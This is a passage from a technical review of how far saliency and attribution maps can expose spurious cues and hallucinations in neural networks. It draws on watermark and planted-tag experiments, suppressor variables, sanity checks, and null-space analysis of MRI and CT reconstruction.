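A model may also fail to use good data without relying on any cue. The cause can be its architecture, as with FSRCNN's small receptive field in Gu and Dong's comparison, or its training, as with the networks Hu and colleagues trained on several tasks together.

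Both faults can occur together. Training adjusts a model to reduce its error, and once a cue accounts for most of the target, little error is left for the model to reduce by learning to use a more difficult measurement.

### Concentration that comes from the method

A saliency map can be concentrated even when the model uses all its inputs. Suppose a model averages ten readings, the first of which is 120 and the others 100. With a baseline of 100 for every reading, integrated gradients give the first reading a score of 2 and the others 0, so the Gini coefficient is 0.9. With a baseline of 0, the first reading scores 12 and the others 10 each, and the coefficient drops to 0.02. The scores in the first map measure how much each reading moves the output away from 100, and only the first reading differs from 100. Someone who reads that map as a list of the inputs the model uses will miss nine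 of them.

Saturation can have the same effect on a plain gradient map. Suppose a model sums min(xᵢ, 1) over ten inputs, where the first input is 0.5 and the others are 2. The gradient is 1 for the first input and 0 for the rest, so the coefficient is again 0.9. The map highlights only the first input, even though it adds just 0.5 to the output and each of the others adds 1.

Bright or sharp-edged objects often attract attribution for similar reasons. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this on networks that distinguish cats from dogs, using three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. The first had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful cue. The second had the watermark on half the dogs and half the cats, and the third had no watermark.

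The first group of networks learned the watermark cue. They ranked a random dog image above a random cat image 92% of the time on data like their training data, but 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, to test images with and without the watermark. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output value backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer.

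In all three groups, the watermarked area received roughly twice the average attribution per pixel. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in this figure, while whether the watermark had been a useful or uninformative cue in training explained at most 3%. A simple edge filter that uses no network also highlighted the watermark.

In a further experiment, they stored the same pictures with high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones. Two of the five methods then gave the watermark less attribution than the same area without it, regardless of how the network was trained. The result for integrated gradients also reversed for networks that had seen watermarks in training. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ could explain that reversal if the baseline was zero, because the new encoding gives a bright watermark small values instead of large ones.

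Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions depend mainly on the test image and hardly on what the network has learned. Their accuracy figures suggest a more cautious reading for networks trained without watermarks. Those networks were 90% accurate on clean images, 87% when half the images of each class had a watermark, and 85% when most of the watermarks were on dogs. The unfamiliar watermark affected their predictions, so a high attribution score for it may correctly describe their behaviour, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a sign of a learned cue. The experiment covered classification, using one kind of network and each method's default settings. Local Attribution Maps would avoid the problem with brightness because blurring preserves brightness, but a sharp-edged label changes a lot under blurring and could still stand out.

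### Inputs that deserve weight without being informative

The opposite inference is also unsafe. A reader may find that a highlighted input has no relation to the target and conclude that the model is at fault. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues give a simple counterexample. One sensor records the signal z together with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the disturbance:

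x₁ = z + d
x₂ = d

If z and d are independent, x₂ alone contains no information about z, yet the right answer, x₁ − x₂, gives the two sensors weights of the same size. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable. It is useful because it contains information about the error in x₁. It is neither genuine information about the target nor a spurious cue, since it doesn't depend on the target and wasn't correlated with it in training.

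Suppose that z is 20 above its average and d is 30 above its own. The two inputs are then 50 and 30 above their averages. Integrated gradients with the averages as the baseline give them scores of +50 and −30, which add up to the correct output of 20. The uninformative sensor's score is larger in magnitude than the whole change in the output. Removing that sensor would be a mistake, because with x₂ fixed at its average, the model would return 50 instead of 20.

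A suppressor may even get more weight than the signal. In another example by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, only the first of two channels differs between two experimental conditions, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Its output correlates with the condition at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

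*A low-cost and shielding-free ultra-low-field brain MRI scanner* describes a scanner that applies this principle to reconstruction. MRI scanners normally stand in a shielded room that keeps out radio interference. This one has ten additional coils that pick up only the interference. A network uses their signals to predict the interference in the main coil, and the software subtracts the prediction before it reconstructs the image. The ten coils' signals contain no information about the patient's brain, but a correct attribution of the image to all eleven coils would still assign them some influence.

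Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, list methods that assign importance to suppressors, including gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP. They also object to the usual check on such methods, which is to remove a highlighted input and see whether performance drops. Removing a suppressor also lowers performance, so a method that highlights one passes the check.

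Whether this counts as an error depends on the purpose of the map. As a description of the inputs that the model uses, the score for x₂ is correct. It is wrong as a description of where the signal is, which is what a neuroscientist or a surgeon may want to know. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues therefore propose replacing each weight in a linear model with the covariance between the input and the model's output. In the example, where the output equals z,

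Cov(x₁, output) = Cov(z + d, z) = Var(z)
Cov(x₂, output) = Cov(d, z) = 0

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors. The signal was present in two corners of the sensor grid, and a stronger disturbance overlapped with it in one of them and extended to a third. Three versions of a linear classifier put large weights on the corner that contained only the disturbance. Their weights had correlations of 0.44 to 0.76 with the true map of the signal, which rose to at least 0.96 after the conversion. One version used a penalty that forces most weights to zero, but its concentrated weights were still not a reliable guide to the signal. They point out that a few large weights can extract a signal present in many sensors, while isolating a signal present in only one may require many weights.

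*Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applies the conversion to a system that turns brain recordings into speech, to find which areas of the cortex contributed. The position is less settled for nonlinear models. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) reports that every method that gave a suppressor zero importance used the statistics of the training data as well as the model. An input may also matter only in combination with another. For example, if the target is the product of two independent inputs that each have a mean of zero, each input has zero covariance with the target, although together they determine it.

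The covariance also does not expose a spurious cue. In case B, the sample number correlated perfectly with the target in training, so the conversion would leave it highlighted.

### When does domain knowledge settle the matter?

A radiologist might object that this is too abstract, because if the saliency map for an X-ray highlights a label in the margin, anyone can see that the label isn't part of the patient.

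Someone who knows how the data were collected can often suggest why saliency is concentrated in one place. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes a saliency map in which the letter R on the X-ray of a COVID-19 patient stood out. The letter marks the patient's right side, and the paper suggests several ways it could have become a cue. Newer machines might print it more often, hospitals in a badly affected region might use such machines, or staff might place it differently for patients lying face down. The map showed only which part of the image to explain, and the explanations all come from knowledge of how people take X-rays.

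Domain knowledge works well here because the letter has a known origin, is separate from the anatomy, and cannot be changed by how the lungs affect the passage of X-rays. The auditor should still confirm that the model uses the letter by covering it and comparing the outputs, because the watermark experiment showed that a conspicuous object can be highlighted in a saliency map whether or not the model learned it as a cue. With a reconstruction model, the auditor must also check which part of the output the map explains. A model that restores the whole X-ray has to restore the letter too, and the letter in the input is the proper evidence for that part of the output.

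Other cases are less clear. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, saliency maps highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, which are clinically relevant, but also breathing tubes, monitor wires and annotations, which the paper describes only as possible shortcuts. An expert can identify all of these items without knowing how much the model's diagnosis depends on each.

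A cue can also share its location with the anatomy. If a scanner leaves a faint noise pattern across the image, a saliency map that highlights the tumour could come from a model that uses the tissue or one that uses the pattern. In MRI, each recorded frequency combines signal from the entire slice, so the raw input has no anatomical locations and a radiologist cannot judge whether a highlighted frequency belongs to a tumour.

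Expert knowledge can lead someone to misjudge a model that uses suppressors. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model needs the patient's age to interpret the reading. A doctor who knows that age has no bearing on the disease might reject the model for using age.

### Observations that separate the causes

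Telling these causes apart requires observations beyond the original map. "Link-breaking cases" in the table are new cases in which the suspected cue and the target no longer occur together, while everything else stays as similar as possible.

| Possible causes | What to observe | How the results differ |
|---|---|---|
| The method or the model | The output after realistic changes to the inputs that the map leaves dark | It changes if the method hid inputs that the model uses, and stays the same if the model ignores them |
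| Baseline or saturation | Maps with another baseline, and gradients at less extreme input values | A different baseline spreads the first kind of map, and moving off the flat part of the function spreads the second |
| Strong use or near-neglect of the input | The total of the unscaled scores | It is large in case A and tiny in case C |
| Local or redundant information | The accuracy of a new model trained without the highlighted inputs | It falls if the information was local and holds if there was another copy |
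| Local information or a cue | The accuracy of the existing model on link-breaking cases | It holds for local information and falls for a cue |
| Redundant information or a cue | The same test | It holds for redundant information and falls for a cue |
| Local information or unused data | The accuracy of well-trained models with all inputs and with only the highlighted ones | The two are equal if the information was local, and all inputs do better if the model left data unused |
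| Redundant information or unused data | The same comparison | The two are equal for exact copies, and all inputs do better if the rest adds something |
| A cue or unused data | The existing model's errors on link-breaking cases | They grow if the model follows a cue and change little if it merely neglects data |
| A cue or a suppressor | The covariance between the highlighted input and the target in the training data | It is clearly different from zero for a cue and near zero for a simple suppressor |

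Some of these tests can give mixed results because a model may follow a cue and neglect good data at the same time. Tests for a cue are also limited in practice, since data from another hospital may not break the link. DeGrave and colleagues warn that external test data alone cannot ensure that a model relies on signs of disease. An auditor can deliberately collect cases that break the link, but must already suspect a particular cue to do so.

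## Can saliency maps reveal a spurious cue that nobody suspects?

Researchers have tested whether saliency maps can reveal an unsuspected cue by using models whose behaviour they knew in advance, because ordinary models come with no correct map to compare against. As *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) explains, the correct map depends on what the network learned, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. Nearly all of these experiments used classifiers, so only some of the findings apply to reconstruction.

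### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

If a method's maps don't depend on what the network learned, they can't reveal a learned cue. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this dependence. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the maps before and after. The other shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised over 95% of them. That network has not learned how images relate to their true labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

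Plain gradients changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while passing gradients back through the network, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers had random weights. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

In a photograph classifier, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomized. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but when pixels were ranked by signed score, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as randomization began. The outline remained because of the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which with a black baseline is large wherever the image is bright, whatever the weights are.

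Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images confounded the comparison. If an image contains a single digit on a black background, any network that responds to shapes may yield a map of the digit, whether or not it has been trained, so similar maps from trained and random networks would not be evidence against the method. They therefore designed tasks with several objects per image. One task placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network, but only the espresso for the trained one.

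This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on training. It doesn't fully explain the 2018 result, since plain gradients did change on the same images. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) also found that several methods in this family hardly respond to a network's later layers. It cites a proof that the calculation converges to a matrix of rank one, so the later layers can rescale the map but not change its pattern.

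Another objection is to how the tests compare maps. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that the structural similarity index is lowest when the two maps are uncorrelated noise. Gradient maps are noisy, so they pass easily. Failing a test can still count against a method, but the scores are a poor way to rank the methods that pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient.

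Newer versions of the test still reveal problems. *Playing the network backward* (2026) fully randomised two networks and examined maps from LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that score whole segments of the image. The pixel rankings changed, but the local edge directions kept a correlation of about 0.86 because the segment outlines came from the input image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to networks that locate objects.

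An auditor can also apply the weight test to a reconstruction network, but Yona and Greenfeld's objection is even stronger there. In a convolutional network, an output patch depends mostly on nearby input pixels even before training, so maps from the trained and random networks will overlap. A fairer test would use patches for which the trained network relies on distant pixels, such as the repeated windows in Gu and Dong's images.

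### Shifting the data without changing the model

A method can also fail in the opposite way, by producing a different map when the model's behaviour is the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, compared two networks that classify handwritten digits. The first took pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. The second took the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. It had the same weights w, and only the constants b in its first layer differed:

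b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm

Here m is the shift, which is −1 for every pixel. The new constants cancel the shift, so the two networks return the same output for every image. Both were 98.3% accurate.

Plain gradients gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input did not. The one-number example shows why. With k = 0.9, a reading of 120 produces an estimate of 118, and the gradient times the input is 0.9 × 120 = 108. If the file stores the reading's difference from 100 instead, the estimate is still 118, but the product is 0.9 × 20 = 18.

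The result for integrated gradients depended on the baseline. The two networks' maps were identical when the baseline was the darkest value in the data, but differed when it was zero, because zero meant black for one network and white for the other. Kindermans and colleagues then replaced the uniform shift with a checkerboard pattern. The first layer again cancelled the shift, but the checkerboard still appeared in the maps for every baseline they tried.

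Integrated gradients would pass all these versions if the user shifted the baseline by the same amount as the data, because x − x′ and the gradients along the path would then stay the same. But the user has to know about the shift, and this is equally a problem in reconstruction, because the first layer cancels the shift regardless of the type of output. Computed tomography (CT) scans, for example, assign water the value 0 and air the value −1000. A baseline of zeros therefore represents a body made of water, but if the software has rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1, the same baseline represents air.

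Local Attribution Maps would pass the uniform version of the test, because blurring leaves a uniform shift unchanged. They would probably fail the checkerboard version, because blurring would erase the pattern that the first layer subtracts, and the network would react to the missing pattern.

### Planted backgrounds, tags and stripes

Neither test measures whether a map can expose a spurious cue, so researchers plant one to find out. In the 2020 debugging study, Adebayo and colleagues placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network classified the backgrounds without animals with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

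They compared the maps of 15 methods with an ideal map that assigns all importance to the background. The structural similarity was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 methods and below 0.08 for the other two. In a second comparison, they weighted the ideal map by each method's own map of the empty background. The scores rose to between 0.78 and 0.98, and one of the two methods that had scored below 0.08 scored 0.98. The second comparison is weaker evidence because its ideal map depends partly on the method being tested.

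The study also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model. With gradient maps, the median was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both. Participants firmly rejected models with wrong training labels or randomised weights, but mainly because they could see the predicted breeds were wrong. Someone looking at a reconstruction often cannot make this check, since a false blood vessel can look just like a real one.

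In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In each task, they added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class as a cue. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to images from other classes changed the prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

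When the test image contained the tag, the maps usually highlighted it. In the bone-age task, maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and integrated gradients scored 0.65 to 0.67 for similarity to a map of the tag alone. However, maps from normal networks also highlighted the tag, scoring 0.46 to 0.56. On the dog images, the gradient map resembled the tag more closely for the network that ignored it (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). The maps did not reliably reveal the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

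Adebayo and colleagues simulated a user who does not suspect the cue by comparing the two networks' maps on images without it. They conclude that the maps gave no warning, but the similarity scores are ambiguous. For bone age, three of the four methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39, which they class as weak similarity, so the maps did differ. Retraining a network can also change its maps, and the comparison does not separate that effect from the effect of the tag. There is a simpler reason to accept their conclusion, which is that an image without the tag has no tag to highlight, and an auditor rarely has a second network known to be free of the cue.

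Their second user study had 200 participants, half of whom knew about possible cues. The table gives the median willingness to recommend a dog-breed model, again from 1 to 5:

| Aid | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
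| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The maps made participants somewhat more doubtful about the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. The medians were the same whether or not participants knew about the cue. Only participants who knew about the cue and used concept scores rejected the model. A concept score measures how strongly a prediction depends on a feature that the user has defined with examples, so it cannot test for a cue that nobody has thought of.

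The design would work for reconstruction. Researchers could add a tag to every training input whose target contains a lesion, then check whether the network draws lesions in healthy patients when the tag is present. But an unsuspecting auditor would find the cue harder to detect than in a classifier, because a classifier has only a few outputs to explain, while a reconstruction has thousands of patches and the map has to explain one that the cue affects. Cues in reconstruction may also be spread out, more like the blurred background than the tag, as are the compression traces that Shimron and colleagues found in MRI training data.

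### Learned cues or conspicuous objects?

Clark and colleagues later found that watermarks attract attribution whether or not a network has learned to use them, which fits the normal networks' maps of the tag. They compared several explanations for a high score. If attribution follows information, the watermark should score highest in networks that learned it as a cue. If attribution reflects suppression, the watermark should also score high in networks trained with watermarks equally common on cats and dogs, because subtracting the watermark from the animal behind it would help them classify the image. If it reflects novelty, the watermark should score high only in networks trained without watermarks. If it reflects visual salience, such as brightness and sharp edges, the training should hardly matter.

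For each of the three training sets, they trained small convolutional networks on five random splits of the photographs, with five sets of starting weights per split. They then computed

relative attribution = mean absolute score in the watermark / mean absolute score in the whole image

These are the averages for cat images with a watermark. The two LRP rows are variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, and deconvolution is a close relative of guided backpropagation:

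| Method | Watermark was a cue | Watermark was uninformative | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

A simple edge filter scored 1.79 on the same images. Learning the cue raised the attribution by 1% to 19%, a small but statistically clear effect. Networks that had never seen a watermark gave it the most attribution under all five methods. An auditor who took the brightest watermark as a sign that a network had learned the cue would therefore have picked the wrong networks every time. Clark and colleagues accept that information and novelty contribute alongside salience. Moving the watermark to random positions gave similar results.

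On images without a watermark, attribution to the spot where the watermark would appear was roughly average for all the networks. Clark and colleagues had reasoned that a network using the cue should also attend to this spot, because a missing watermark suggests a cat. But integrated gradients compares each image with a black baseline, which also has no watermark, so the method has no difference in the watermark to attribute there. This is another reason an auditor can't discover a cue from maps of clean images.

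A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, with brightness as the cue. In one training set, half the animal images were darker than normal and half the vehicle images were brighter. Given a random image from each class, networks trained on this set could tell which was which 97% of the time on similar data, but only 64% when brightness was uninformative. Clark and colleagues then measured how much attribution went to the lightness values rather than to hue and saturation. For four of the five methods, this share rose with the brightness of the test image, regardless of what the network had learned.

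Deconvolution was the exception. It gave more weight to lightness in both darkened and brightened images, but only for networks that had learned brightness as a cue, which is what a good detector should do. Yet *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists deconvolution among the methods that fail the 2018 weight test, so passing that test and detecting a learned cue seem to be different abilities.

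Two features of the design limit how far the results generalise. Integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε all multiply by pixel values in some form, which could explain much of the effect of brightness. The study did not test plain gradients, which lack this factor. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values of the scores, and the 2018 tests had shown that the signs can change with the network while the absolute values stay similar. Signed maps might therefore separate learned cues from conspicuous objects better than the absolute-value maps did.

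The concern about brightness also applies to reconstruction, but the concern about edges may not. A classifier may not need most edges in a photograph, but a restoration network has to reproduce them, so its saliency map may be correct even if it resembles the output of an edge filter.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Clark and colleagues warn that artificial lesions and other conspicuous planted objects may make attribution methods look better than they are. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* partly avoids this problem by placing coloured shapes on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The network has to classify the shape, so the correct map should cover only the shape, assuming the network learned to rely on nothing else.

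*Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) removes this assumption for models with structured outputs, such as a time of day on a 24-hour circle. Each of its synthetic images has two halves, which pass through separate branches of the network. One half affects only the output vector's length, which the decoder discards, so this half cannot change the prediction and any attribution to it is an error. The score is the share of attribution on the other half, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

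The same problem exists in the pipeline that reconstructs images from brain activity. If the generator ignores one of the latent features, an attribution computed for the latent features could credit brain signals that have no effect on the image. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) studies segmentation networks, whose output is closer to a reconstruction because they label every pixel of an image. There still seems to be no benchmark that plants a known cue in an image-to-image reconstruction model. Until one exists, claims that saliency maps expose unsuspected cues in such models rest largely on analogy with classifiers.

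### Using a map to decide where to intervene

Saliency maps have led people to real cues. In a well-known case that Clark and colleagues discuss, layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark when the task was to tell horses from cars, and the watermark was more common in one class than in the other. Results from Clark and colleagues suggest that the map might have highlighted the watermark even if it had been equally common in both. The discovery still stands because someone checked how often the watermark appeared in each class.

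A saliency map can suggest which parts of the input to change first, such as a label or a distant patch, which is useful when changing every part would take too much compute, as it often does for a full Causal Effect Map. An edge map of the same input is a useful control, since a region that stands out in both maps may score highly only because of its appearance.

For a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions on inputs that contain it, for the output it is supposed to affect. An auditor with no cue in mind can only approximate this by sampling images from every scanner and hospital in the training data and explaining several output features for each image. The auditor also needs to spot-check some dark regions of the map, because a saturated or duplicated input can matter without getting a high score. If a cue is spread across the whole image, as a compression trace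 is, there is no specific region to replace, so the auditor has to start from the records of how the data were collected and processed.

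## Which parts of the output could the input have determined?

An auditor who knows the measurement process A can use it to work out which parts of a reconstruction the data could have determined, whatever network produced it. The auditor can do this without examining the network, as attribution methods do, and without suspecting a particular cue. This works for MRI, CT and super-resolution, where engineers can write A down at least approximately, but not for reconstruction from brain activity.

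### Two pixels and one reading

Suppose an image has two pixels with the values (3, 1), and the instrument records only their sum, 4. Every pair that adds up to 4 equals (2, 2) plus some multiple of (1, −1), and the true image is (2, 2) + (1, −1). The recorded sum determines the (2, 2) part but not the multiple of (1, −1), because raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the sum.

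The null space of A is the set of images that A maps to zero, which here are the multiples of (1, −1). Any image splits in exactly one way into a free component, which lies in the null space, and a measured component, which is perpendicular to the null space.

Suppose a network returns (1, 3). The sum is 4, so the output matches the reading exactly. Its whole error, (−2, 2), lies in the free component. The network has swapped the bright and dark pixels, and comparing its output with the reading can't reveal the swap.

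The pseudoinverse A⁺ computes the measured component from the data. Among the images that fit the data best, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, which for a reading of 4 is (2, 2). It also splits any given image z:

measured component = A⁺Az
free component = z − A⁺Az

When an MRI scan skips some frequencies, the pseudoinverse sets them to zero and transforms the result back into an image. The free component consists of the skipped frequencies. Since each frequency combines signal from the whole slice, a lesion usually has some of its contrast in both the measured and the free component.

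### Why noise calls for a truncated pseudoinverse

Suppose the instrument also records one hundredth of the difference between the two pixels. Without noise, the readings are 4 and 0.02, and the pseudoinverse recovers (3, 1) exactly. But if noise raises the second reading to 0.07, the pseudoinverse divides it by 0.01, gets a difference of 7, and returns (5.5, −1.5).

The singular value decomposition describes this for any linear A. It finds a set of image patterns uₙ, each of which A turns into a data pattern vₙ multiplied by a singular value sₙ. The pseudoinverse divides by the same sₙ, so it magnifies noise wherever sₙ is small. In the example, the singular values are 1.41 for the sum and 0.014 for the difference, and noise in the weak reading grows about 71-fold. A truncated pseudoinverse keeps only the P patterns whose singular values exceed a cut-off:

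A⁺ₚ = Σₙ₌₁ᴾ (1/sₙ) uₙvₙᵀ

Here it drops the difference and returns (2, 2), which is closer to the truth than (5.5, −1.5). *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) adds the dropped patterns to the null space and calls the result the generalised null space.

When the input is noisy, the boundary between measured and free patterns depends on how much noise magnification the auditor will accept. Rodgers's averaging kernel avoids a hard boundary because it can give each pattern a weight between 0 and 1.

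A network that tries to recover the weak patterns has the same problem. Volpe and colleagues explain that in microscopy, because the measurement loses information, a little noise in the recording can cause a huge change in the reconstruction.

### Hallucination maps

Bhadra and colleagues use the split to define two maps of a reconstruction ẑ. The measurement-space map compares its measured component with the one computed directly from the data x:

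A⁺ₚAẑ − A⁺ₚx

The null-space map is the free component of ẑ minus the free component of the true object. It is set to zero at any pixel where the free component of ẑ is zero. These are the maps for three possible outputs when the truth is (3, 1) and the only reading is the sum, 4:

| Output | Measurement-space map | Null-space map | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (0, 0) | (−2, 2) | (−2, 2) |
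| (2, 4) | (1, 1) | (−2, 2) | (−1, 3) |
| (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |

The last row is the pseudoinverse's output. It has no hallucinations by definition, because the pseudoinverse uses no prior, but it is still wrong. Bhadra and colleagues acknowledge that such an image can contain artefacts.

A non-zero measurement-space map doesn't always indicate a fault either. In the one-number example with the poor instrument, the reading was 120 and the best estimate was 102. If the auditor counts the reading as measured, the map shows −18 even for this best estimate.

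The main limit is that the null-space map requires the free component of the true object, which the scanner did not record. Like a Causal Effect Map, it therefore works only for test data with a complete reference. Computing the free component of the reconstruction requires only the output and A, so an auditor can always show how much of a suspicious structure depends on the prior, but cannot show whether that part is correct without a reference.

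To try out the maps, Bhadra and colleagues simulated a simplified MRI scanner that recorded a third of the frequency lines. They trained a U-Net, a common type of network for turning one image into another, on 2,500 images of adult brains. The test sets were 69 adult images and 69 images from a study of children with epilepsy. For comparison, they used two methods that need no training images: total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and deep image prior, which fits an untrained network to the data of a single scan.

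They smoothed each null-space map, kept the top 5% of its values, and removed small patches. They then measured the structural similarity between reconstruction and truth in the regions that remained. The medians were:

| Test images | U-Net | Total variation | Deep image prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Children | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The U-Net's learned prior gave it a clear advantage on adults, but the advantage disappeared on children. In one child's scan, the U-Net drew distinct false structures that the other two methods did not. The children's images also came from different scanners, so the experiment does not show whether anatomy or equipment was responsible. Because the procedure always keeps the top 5%, the size of the flagged area does not indicate how much a method hallucinates.

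The maps also separated some causes of error. The test data contained phase noise, which represented mistakes in the model of the scanner. In one adult scan, this noise produced the same false structure in all three reconstructions. This structure appeared in the ordinary error map but not in the processed null-space map.

Bhadra and colleagues attribute errors in the null-space map solely to the prior. This seems too strong for a trained network, because it computes the null-space component from noisy data, and the noise can change the result. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) uses small, deliberately chosen changes to the input to make two MRI networks hallucinate.

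### What does a data-consistency check prove?

A data-consistency check applies A to the reconstruction and tests whether the result matches the data to within the noise level ε. If A and ε are right, a reconstruction that fails this check cannot be the true object.

Iagaru and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction passes, any false detail in it must have almost no effect on the scanner's measurements. The data lie within ε of what the true object would produce and within ε of what the reconstruction would produce, so those two sets of measurements differ by at most 2ε. This rules out a false tumour that would have changed the data by more than 2ε.

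The check provides no evidence about the free component. If the reading is 4, the outputs (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1000, −996) all pass because each pair sums to 4.

Software can also enforce consistency by subtracting A⁺(Aẑ − x) from the output. The output (2, 4) adds up to 6, which is 2 more than the measured sum, so the correction subtracts 1 from each pixel and returns (1, 3). This removes the measurement-space error but leaves the pixels in the wrong order. The leading fastMRI entries also had a data-fidelity step, and some still produced false structures.

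Iagaru and colleagues also bound the remaining errors using the diameter of the feasible set. This set contains all realistic objects that fit the data to within the noise, and its diameter is the largest distance between any two of them. If pixel values cannot be negative, a reading of 4 allows everything from (0, 4) to (4, 0), a diameter of 5.7. Any single answer is wrong by at least half of that, 2.8, for some object in the set. The cautious answer (2, 2) is never wrong by more than this. A realistic answer that fits the data is never wrong by more than the full diameter.

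These bounds do not depend on the network, so adding noise during training does not lower them, although it makes a network more stable. If the outputs hardly vary when the data vary within the noise, the network must be wrong about some of the objects that fit the data. Lowering the bounds requires better measurements or a narrower set of realistic objects.

In practice, nobody has a complete list of realistic brains. A diameter computed from a dataset can only underestimate the true one. Iagaru and colleagues searched more than 16,500 brain slices for two that would give indistinguishable data at eightfold acceleration, and found none. They therefore made such pairs themselves:

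1. Check that the reconstruction is realistic and consistent with the data.
2. Take a detail, such as a cyst, from another scan and place it where the question arises.
3. Keep only the free component of the change, and blend its edges into the reconstruction.
4. Inspect the result. If it looks realistic and differs in substance from the reconstruction, the data cannot tell the two apart. If removing the measured component has ruined the detail, a consistent method could not have invented or missed it in that form.

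This test needs no true image, so a radiologist could use it for a new patient. (Other tests insert a structure that does appear in the data, to see whether the network shows it.) Iagaru and colleagues applied this test to a U-Net. They could add or remove blood vessels and add a pineal cyst, and the altered scans looked realistic. When they computed the measurements for these scans and ran the network on those measurements, none of the changes appeared in its output, so the network would miss that cyst if a patient had it.

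By contrast, much of a larger mass would have appeared in the measurements, and the part they left free looked quite unlike the original on its own. A method consistent with the measurements could not have invented that mass. Iagaru and colleagues were unsure whether the leftover image still looked realistic, so the last step depends on someone's judgement.

They also replaced the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space, in 2,000 scans and analysed 1,686 of the resulting pairs. The network's larger error on each pair was rarely as low as half the distance between the two images, but was of the same order of magnitude. They had excluded pairs whose reconstructions differed too much, so the result does not show how often a changed ventricle would go unnoticed.

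### Recent measures for MRI and CT

Most published evaluations still rely on averages over the whole image. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, calculate that erasing a stroke lesion of 100 mm³ would change the PSNR of a brain scan by about 0.03 dB. They reviewed 263 studies and found only 18 that recorded both a whole-image score and a human reader's assessment of the same data. They classified the studies from titles, abstracts and index terms, so the true number may be higher.

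Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, have developed a test that compares small patches instead. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, cut the reconstruction and a reference image into matching patches. They separate each patch into rings of spatial frequency, from coarse shapes to fine edges, and calculate how well the two patches agree in each ring:

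FRC = Σ f₁f₂* / √(Σ|f₁|² × Σ|f₂|²)

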